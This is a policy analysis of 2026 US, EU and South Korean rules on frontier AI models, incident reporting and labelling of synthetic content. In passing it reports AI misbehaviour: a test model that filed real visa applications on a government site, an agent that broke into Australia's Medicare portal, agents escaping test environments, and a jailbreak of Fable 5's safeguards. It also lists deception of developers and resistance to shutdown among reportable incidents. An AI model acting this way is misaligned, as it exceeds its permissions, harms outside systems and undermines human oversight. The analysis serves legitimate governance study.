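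The Atlantic Council traces the decision to reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the administration had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't judge how serious the danger was.

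Commerce let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

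The government obtained a reporting commitment through private negotiations with one company, under threat of renewed export controls. Other developers can't read the full terms or tell whether similar ones would apply to them.

The Center for American Progress calls the suspension a stark contradiction of the order's promise not to require licences. It probably did contradict the spirit of that promise, but section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises, and section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Just Security, a legal site, points out that the administration could not lawfully have set up a permit system without a statute, and that the order invokes none. Commerce relied on export control law, which can affect any service with foreign users or staff. The Atlantic Council thinks this was a poor fit, because export controls normally target particular uses, such as weapons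 development, and this one took a whole product offline.

Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and the framework did not exist yet, so the suspension was not a punishment for refusing to be tested. If anything, a company could conclude that taking part offers little protection. The government's motives are harder to judge because the Defense Department had a separate dispute with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply-chain risk in March. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

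OpenAI's experience is better evidence that the scheme isn't fully voluntary. The company had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. No public order had required OpenAI to wait, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

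*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the technology industry, had already described the order as a de facto licensing regime. That description seems right for the leading American developers, at least in the summer of 2026. A smaller company that the government never invited faces no such pressure and may even want to be included.

### The October task force

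On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the task force's jobs include carrying out an accord on "super intelligence" that the White House had reached with six developers, and Clayton may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which implies that it isn't legally binding.

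The task force's first case again involved Anthropic. One of the company's test models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government. The task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

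The task force's leaders warned companies that late notification "will not be tolerated", but this apparent reporting duty seems to lack a legal basis. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), citing a White House account, reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, took on the job of designing a system for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The incident-handling practices that NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency published on 16 October are voluntary.

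Threats may also discourage the reports that officials want. After the Fable 5 shutdown, the Atlantic Council warned that companies may stop sharing information if their disclosures can trigger enforcement. The task force appears to have recognised the problem. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that it has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, though this is a software vendor's news item and so a weak source. The task force has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

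## The 2026 House bills on frontier developers and AI incidents

The Super Intelligence Force told AI developers in October 2026 to disclose incidents immediately, apparently without a law to back the demand. Two bills in the House of Representatives would provide that legal backing. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bases a company's duties on how much computing power it has used to train a model and how much money it earns and spends. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists the events and abilities that a developer must report, and leaves the Commerce Department to decide which models are dangerous enough to qualify. It sets no thresholds for computing power, revenue or spending.

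Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Its five original cosponsors include Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsors the AI Incident Reporting Act, whose text is dated 23 June.

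### The June draft and synthetic content

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June. That draft also had titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. In *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, Baeza Garcia (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, as a stand-alone measure drawn from that draft.

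The June draft covered synthetic content but did not require anyone to report on it. Section 102 directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop tools and voluntary guidelines for detecting and labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from. Section 4.5 of Biden's order had called for similar work three years earlier.

To address deepfake scams, the draft would have raised the maximum fines for mail, wire and bank fraud, money laundering and impersonating a federal official when the crime was committed "with the assistance of artificial intelligence". That wording covers a caller who clones an official's voice, but also a fraudster who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a letter. The maximum prison terms would have stayed the same, at 20 years for wire fraud and three for impersonation.

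None of this is in the FRONTIER Act, which covers only catastrophic risk from frontier models. The sponsors also left out the draft's protection for whistleblowers. Members of the public, and so presumably employees, could still send the government confidential incident reports, a channel that Commerce's 2024 proposal lacked. But an employer could punish an employee for using it, unless another law prohibited that.

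### Three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later refinement. Commerce's 2024 proposal left unclear whether refinement counted.

Any company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. To enter either of the two higher tiers, a company must meet both a revenue test and a spending test, based on its finances over the previous 36 months.

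| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Incident reports; a public report on each new model |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework; quarterly risk summaries; yearly audit; registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

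Because a company must pass both tests, a laboratory that had spent $10 billion but sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier. A company must include its affiliates' figures, but the bill's definition of an affiliate looks faulty because it covers only companies linked "through an intermediary". On a literal reading, a laboratory would count the revenue of a parent that owned it through a holding company but not of one that owned it directly, which the sponsors surely did not intend.

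Every frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents, of which the bill lists four:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of the model
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

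A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. The report goes to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must instead tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The bill makes the 24-hour rule an exception to the 72-hour rule, probably by mistake, so if it is read literally, the Commerce Department might not be told about the most urgent incidents.

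A developer must publish its report on a new model by the day of release. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, and how far outsiders took part in those assessments. The developer may black out trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and send the Under Secretary the full version.

### What the larger companies would have to file

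Every three months, a large developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. The sponsors took this requirement almost word for word from California's SB 53 but made it stricter in one way. Under SB 53, a developer can move to another reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, whereas under the federal bill the Under Secretary would have to agree.

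A large developer must also register, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, contacts and owners. A privately held company must name everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more, while a publicly traded one need only name an owner of at least 50 per cent. Registration is not a licence, because the bill does not let the Under Secretary reject a company on safety grounds.

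The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is about 1 per cent of the average yearly AI spending of a company that has just entered the tier, so the fine would not deter much. The statement identifies the company but not its models, and the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent to the advance notice of training runs in Commerce's 2024 proposal. Officials would probably first learn of a new model from a quarterly summary, after the company had begun using it.

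Large developers must also hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they follow their own published safety framework. Because a company can fully follow a weak framework, very large developers must retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The organisation reports at least every six months and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first.

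These organisations must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill gives no method for comparing the two. They would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small and disputed chance of an engineered epidemic. An organisation reluctant to condemn a popular model could nearly always find enough benefits to justify it.

A developer that breaks these rules could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. The registration rule is an exception and has its own smaller fine.

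The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that Biden's order did not contain. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and a final one lasts 90 days unless the Secretary renews it based on new findings. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeys could go to prison for up to ten years.

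This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026, Commerce could not have relied on that ground when it used export controls to take Fable 5 offline. To act on that ground, it would have had to state its preliminary reasons and give Anthropic a hearing and a decision within 30 days of a request. This is an improvement on a letter with 90 minutes' notice. However, an official who gave another reason, such as espionage, could still use export controls. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it, so a company might lose six weeks of business to a mistake.

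### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could use regulations to raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not to lower them. The bill requires a review at least every two years, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The one-way rule is hard to reconcile with the Under Secretary's instructions. The Under Secretary must set thresholds that cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. More efficient algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Under the rule, an Under Secretary who found dangerous models at 5 × 10^25 operations could only ask Congress to act.

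The rule would at least protect smaller companies from an agency that wants to extend its own reach. Romney's S. 5616 would have done the same by leaving all changes to Congress. Computing power and spending are disputed measures of danger, and because the rule works in only one direction, it is more important to set the initial figures correctly.

### Reporting abilities and near misses

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The bill sets no numerical threshold itself, so Commerce could choose 10^26 operations, a score on a hacking test, or both, and could raise or lower the threshold.

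Developers of the designated models would have seven days to report what the bill calls reportable activity. This includes misbehaviour by a model, such as trying to deceive its evaluators, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission. It also includes theft of a model's weights, and attempted thefts that had a credible prospect of success. Developers would also have to report that a model could materially speed up cyberattacks on important software, help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon, or automate AI research in ways with serious implications for security, even if nobody has yet used it for any of these things.

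The FRONTIER Act differs greatly from Moran's bill here. Suppose a company finds in testing that its new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Moran's bill would give the company a week to tell the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act would not count the finding as an incident, so the government would learn of it in a quarterly summary, if the company is large and already uses the model in-house, or in the public report at release.

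Developers would also have to report near misses if harm was reasonably likely and their own safeguards did nothing to prevent it. For example, an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, might obtain a password to a water company's control system but fail to get in only because the company happened to change the password that morning. The developer would have to report this. If the developer's own monitoring had stopped the agent, the near-miss provision would not apply, though the attempted break-in might still be reportable as misbehaviour. This limit seems reasonable, because reports on every blocked attempt would make the useful ones harder to find.

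The bill's weak point is that it lets Commerce designate models one at a time. A company that discovered a dangerous ability in a new model would then have no duty to report it until officials had designated that model, and they might not know it existed. The bill also lets Commerce write a rule covering every model above a stated level of ability, which would avoid this problem.

The Secretary of Commerce would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of a report showing an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. Companies that failed to report could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's rate.

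### Using a report against the company that made it

Companies may withhold reports that could be used against them in court. Moran's bill therefore bars the use of a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it in civil, criminal or administrative proceedings. This protection also covers messages and documents that the company created solely to prepare the report. Federal, state and local governments may not use the information to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it.

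The protection has three limits. Agencies may use a report to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. They may also use it to enforce the reporting duty. Finally, the company remains liable for the underlying event if someone can prove the case from other evidence. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's records, the hospital could still sue using its own server logs, but could not demand a copy of the developer's report.

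The bill does not make clear how its ban on using reports "to regulate" fits with its permission to prevent risks. If seven reports in a month showed that one company's agents kept escaping their test environments, and Commerce told the company to stop running them, the bill does not settle whether that would be prohibited regulation or permitted prevention. It is also unclear whether Commerce could use the reports to write a general rule for all developers, since the rule would also regulate those that had reported.

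The FRONTIER Act has no comparable protection. Large developers must comply with their own safety frameworks, so an honest incident report could show that a company had broken its framework and expose it to penalties of $1 million a day. This would make prosecution easier, but it would also give companies a reason to interpret "incident" narrowly. The Atlantic Council gave a similar warning after the Fable 5 shutdown. Moran's approach seems better for a law meant mainly to learn what is going wrong, if agencies have other ways to investigate.

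The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 for documents on recent security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The commission was investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law, and it sent the subpoenas after the companies had disclosed the incidents.

### The Australian Medicare breach

One of those incidents is a good test of both bills. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

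OpenAI would almost certainly have been a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act, so the question is whether the breach was a critical safety incident. Nobody is reported to have taken model weights. The Australian prime minister called the direct effects minor, which rules out harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The deception provision would apply only if the agent had tricked OpenAI itself in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk.

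That leaves "loss of control", which the bill does not define. In a narrow sense, a developer loses control when it can no longer stop or correct a model, and OpenAI could presumably have shut this agent down once it noticed. In a broader sense, a developer loses control when its agent enters a government system without anyone's permission. A company's lawyers would probably prefer the narrow sense. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office does not define the term either, and it describes the Under Secretary's power to write rules as narrow, so it may be hard to settle the meaning by regulation.

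The June draft would have covered the breach more clearly, because its list of critical safety incidents included any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", and OpenAI's safeguards had failed to keep the agent out. The sponsors removed those words in July. They may have thought the phrase would also cover every time a user got a chatbot to bypass a content filter, which would have produced a great many reports.

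Moran's bill fits the case much better, assuming Commerce had designated the model. Its list of misbehaviour includes attempts to "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges". The list ends with behaviour that would "otherwise undermine" human control of the model, so OpenAI could have made the possible but strained argument that an agent which broke in merely to finish its task was not resisting control.

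The other objection concerns testing. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of disclosures that AI agents had breached outside systems during tests. Moran's bill excuses behaviour that appears solely because an evaluation was designed to elicit it, but only if the model was not in production use and the behaviour does not suggest that the model would act similarly in production. An unplanned break-in at a real health portal would probably not meet those conditions.

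| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely trigger | Loss of control | Attempt to gain unauthorised access |
| Main doubt | The bill does not define the term | Commerce must first have designated the model |
| Deadline | 72 hours | Seven days |
| Maximum penalty for 30 days' delay | $30 million | $60 million |

Under both bills, the time limit for reporting starts when the developer knows or reasonably believes that an incident has happened. It would have started in June only if OpenAI had noticed the breach then. A company that monitors its agents badly would therefore have more time to report an incident, although large developers would have to explain in their frameworks how they identify incidents.

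Neither bill would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The reports go to the US Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act restricts them to staff with a specific need to know, and Moran's bill expressly allows sharing only with other American agencies. US officials might have warned Australia anyway, perhaps under Moran's provision for preventing risks to public safety, but they would have had no duty to. This is a serious omission for an incident with a foreign victim, and it would be easy to fix.

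California's SB 53 was already in force but probably did not apply, because it counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no indication that anyone was hurt.

Australia's prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning its own rules, which Information Age described as an AI crackdown. Under an Australian reporting duty, the notice could at least go to the country whose system the agent had entered.

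### The state laws that the FRONTIER Act would displace

According to the summary from Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is aimed at closely related state laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could no longer impose their own duties on developers to publish information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits of how they manage it, or report incidents.

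The table lists the California and New York laws alongside the federal proposals. New York's legislature passed a different version of the RAISE Act in 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's law more closely.

| Law or bill | Models covered | Test for a large developer | Incident report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
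| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | 72 hours |
| Great American AI Act draft | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
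| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce decides | None | Seven days; sooner if there is imminent danger |

The laws are similar because their drafters borrowed from one another. The June draft copied California's deadline, and the FRONTIER Act then adopted New York's shorter one. The federal bill's incident reporting rules are stricter than those in the California law it would replace. Companies that must now report to California would have 12 fewer days to report, and would have to report a theft of weights or a loss of control even if it injured no one.

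States would keep their general laws, their rules on how businesses and individuals use AI, their protections for children and their control over what their own agencies buy. State laws that require labels on synthetic content would probably survive too, because the clause covers only catastrophic risk and incident reports.

Moran's bill has no general preemption clause. If both the bill and SB 53 applied, a developer would report the same theft of model weights to the federal and California governments. The bill does override state public records laws for anything a company sends to the Commerce Department.

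### For and against a single federal law

According to Ripon Advance, the sponsors want uniform national standards so that rules don't differ from state to state. They went further in their June draft, describing AI development as a matter of national economic importance and international competitiveness that requires uniform federal oversight. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, also wants a single set of rules, according to Broadband Breakfast (2026).

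The case is strongest for audits, because two states could demand different auditors, with different access to a company's secrets, for the same model. It is weaker for incident reports. A company that can meet New York's 72-hour deadline can also meet California's 15-day one, and sending a similar form to three offices is not a great burden for a developer that has trained a model with 10^26 operations. But the definitions differ, so its lawyers would have more to check.

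Security is perhaps a better argument. Every office that holds reports on weaknesses in frontier models is another target for spies, and the federal government has more experience guarding such material than a state emergency agency. But the FRONTIER Act would undo some of this benefit by letting any state attorney general opt in to receive incident reports and quarterly summaries. The sponsors evidently thought state enforcement was worth the risk. An attorney general who opts in could also sue for penalties, unless the federal Attorney General is already suing over the same violation.

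Opponents include the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group led by Alan Butler. EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The title of Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) summarizes the group's position. That position is a good objection to an executive order, but it does not apply to the FRONTIER Act, because Congress can displace state law by statute.

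A more relevant objection is that preemption removes state laws as a backstop. In June, a safety group complained that the draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's preemption would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, while the FRONTIER Act's is permanent. The Act preempts fewer state laws than the draft, which would have blocked any state law specifically regulating how developers build AI models. But if the federal scheme turned out badly, the states would have to wait for Congress to change it.

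The wording makes this worse because the clause protects developers of any AI model, not only frontier models. A state could not require incident reports from the maker of a specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations, even though the federal bill would not require them either. And if the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27, states still could not require reports from the companies that the federal system no longer covered.

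Preemption of state laws would also start too early. The bill gives no later date for it, so it would begin on enactment, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. For some months, companies might not have to report incidents to anyone. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence that keeps state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

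It is unclear whether the clause would displace existing state laws, because it stops states only from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations". The summary shows that the sponsors want to displace existing laws, but a state could argue in court, perhaps successfully, that an obligation in force since January 2026 is not new. The June draft was clearer, because it barred states from establishing, continuing or enforcing the laws it covered.

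On balance, there is a good case for a single federal incident report with a short deadline, but a much weaker case for barring states from covering developers that the federal law leaves out.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill seems to have passed the House by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026). It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act was one of the 11. In September, Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues. The Great American AI Act was a discussion draft in June, and its provisions on frontier models went forward in revised form as the FRONTIER Act.

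Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In the next Congress, Obernolte and Moran will be in the minority, and Trahan's party will decide which bills reach the floor. New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

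## How the EU and South Korea cover both content and large models

Congress has dealt with deepfakes and frontier models in separate laws and bills. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, each cover both in one statute, but with different duties. A company that generates synthetic content mostly has to disclose this to the people who see it, while one that trains a very large model has to report to the authorities.

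### Labels for the audience in Europe

The EU's rules on content are in Article 50 of the AI Act. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, counts four duties in it: two for providers, which develop AI systems, and two for deployers, which use them. One requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), the European Commission's guidelines apply this duty to AI agents, which must also disclose whom they are acting for.

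The second paragraph contains the duty closest to what the American deepfake laws cover. A provider whose system generates audio, images, video or text must give the output a machine-readable mark and make it detectable as artificial. The marks must be as effective, robust and reliable as is technically feasible, and the provider may take costs into account. The text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user put in, so a spelling checker's output needs no mark.

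Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Unlike the American definition of digital content forgery, this definition does not depend on intent. A European party that made an advertisement like the one of James Talarico would have to label it even if it did not mean to mislead voters. For an obviously satirical or artistic work, the disclosure can be made in a way that does not interfere with the audience's enjoyment.

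AI-written text also needs a disclosure if its purpose is to inform the public on matters of public interest. A publisher can leave the disclosure out if somebody has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Most newspapers could meet these conditions without changing much.

The Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate therefore has no duty to label it, though he may have broken criminal law and the tool's provider should have marked the image. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned the sale of AI systems intended to make such images. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent,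 unless the provider has taken reasonable precautions.

Article 50 requires companies to give this information to "the natural persons concerned", at the latest when they first encounter the system or its output. It does not require routine reports to a regulator. If an advertising agency in Madrid uses an AI tool to make a fake video of a footballer drinking a brand of coffee, the tool's provider marks the file and the agency labels the advertisement. Neither has to tell an authority that the video exists, or whether the mark survived when somebody uploaded the video to a social network.

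Regulators can, however, request information from companies. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises most services built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both, as well as AI built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest. The AI Office can send a company a simple request, which the company may decline to answer, or a formal decision, which it must obey. Misleading answers to either can bring a fine.

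The Commission's reasons explain why the notice goes to the audience rather than to officials in Brussels. Its *Guidelines on transparency of AI-generated content* cite misinformation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception, and people can partly protect themselves against all of these if they know what they are looking at. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that "Europeans have a right to know" whether AI has made or altered what they see, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling* (2026).

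### Notifying the Commission of a large model

For models, the Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Systemic risks are risks that are specific to the most advanced models and can significantly affect the EU market, for instance by harming public health or security. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, places a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure.

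*Article 52*, in the same edition, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or of learning that it will meet it. Companies allocate computing power before they start a large run, so they usually know in advance that the model will cross the threshold. The Commission should therefore hear about a large model during training or earlier, which the FRONTIER Act would not ensure. If the EU's two weeks began only when the model crossed the threshold, the notice could come much later. The cluster of 50,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would pass 10^25 operations in about six days at 40 per cent utilisation, and a company could more than triple that total before its notice was due.

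Along with its notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company might show that a model trained very inefficiently performs no better than much smaller ones. The arguments must concern the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission finds them insufficient, the model remains classified as presenting systemic risks.

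The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but it must give new reasons.

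This makes 10^25 less rigid than the thresholds in the American bills. The Commission must also amend the figure when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it necessary. Unlike the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act, it may lower the threshold as well as raise it.

Article 55 imposes four continuing duties on the provider of a model in this class. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack; and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office. The article requires these reports "without undue delay" but gives no number of days (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). Article 73 sets a separate duty for incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, according to a European Commission draft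 on serious incidents (2025).

Providers of smaller general-purpose models have fewer duties. They must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office if asked, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

### When somebody modifies the model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data. If the law treated each of them as the provider of a new model, a hospital that adapted a chatbot to its own records might have the same duties as the company that built the chatbot.

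Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The trillion-parameter chatbot from the first section took 10^26 operations to train, and a third of that is about 3.3 × 10^25. Hardly any hospital or bank will come near that figure when modifying a model. If the modifier doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A modifier who exceeds the threshold generally has to document only the modification, for instance by describing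 the new training data.

The test spares small businesses, but it measures the work that went into a modification better than the danger that results. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original computing power, far below a third. Since the test is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that such a change significantly affected systemic risk. But it would first have to find out about the modification, and a person who doesn't count as a provider has no duty to report it.

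### What the codes of practice add

The Act leaves much of the detail to two voluntary codes. The first, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, appeared in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the code's first signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

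Signatories to the safety chapter write a framework that explains how they assess and control systemic risks, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. They also send the AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time they release the model, though the public may see only a summary. The report describes the model, the risks the company found, the tests it ran and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

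The code also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. They run from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Serious incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

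The provider then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. The EU's ten-day limit for reporting a death is longer than California's 24-hour limit for reporting imminent danger to life.

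The second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, appeared on 10 June 2026. Its first draft, from December 2025, recommended using several kinds of mark together because each fails in different ways. For example, metadata is lost in a screenshot, but a watermark embedded in the pixels may survive. The draft also called for free tools that let anyone check a file, and for a common icon on deepfakes. The Commission promised in *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* to list the signatories in July 2026.

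The Commission says in *How to sign the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* that it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, which somewhat reduces their uncertainty. But under the July 2026 amendments, neither code creates a legal presumption that a signatory complies with the Act. If the Commission decides that the marking code is inadequate, it can write binding common rules.

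### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed several parts of the Act but left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. The dates below come from the regulation and from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models, including notification and incident reports |
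| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, and the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks from generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Main rules for high-risk systems |

EU legislators gave providers of existing generative systems four extra months to mark their output, so that they could adapt without disrupting the market. Deployers got no extra time to label deepfakes. The providers' extension has only just ended, so there is little evidence yet on whether the marks work.

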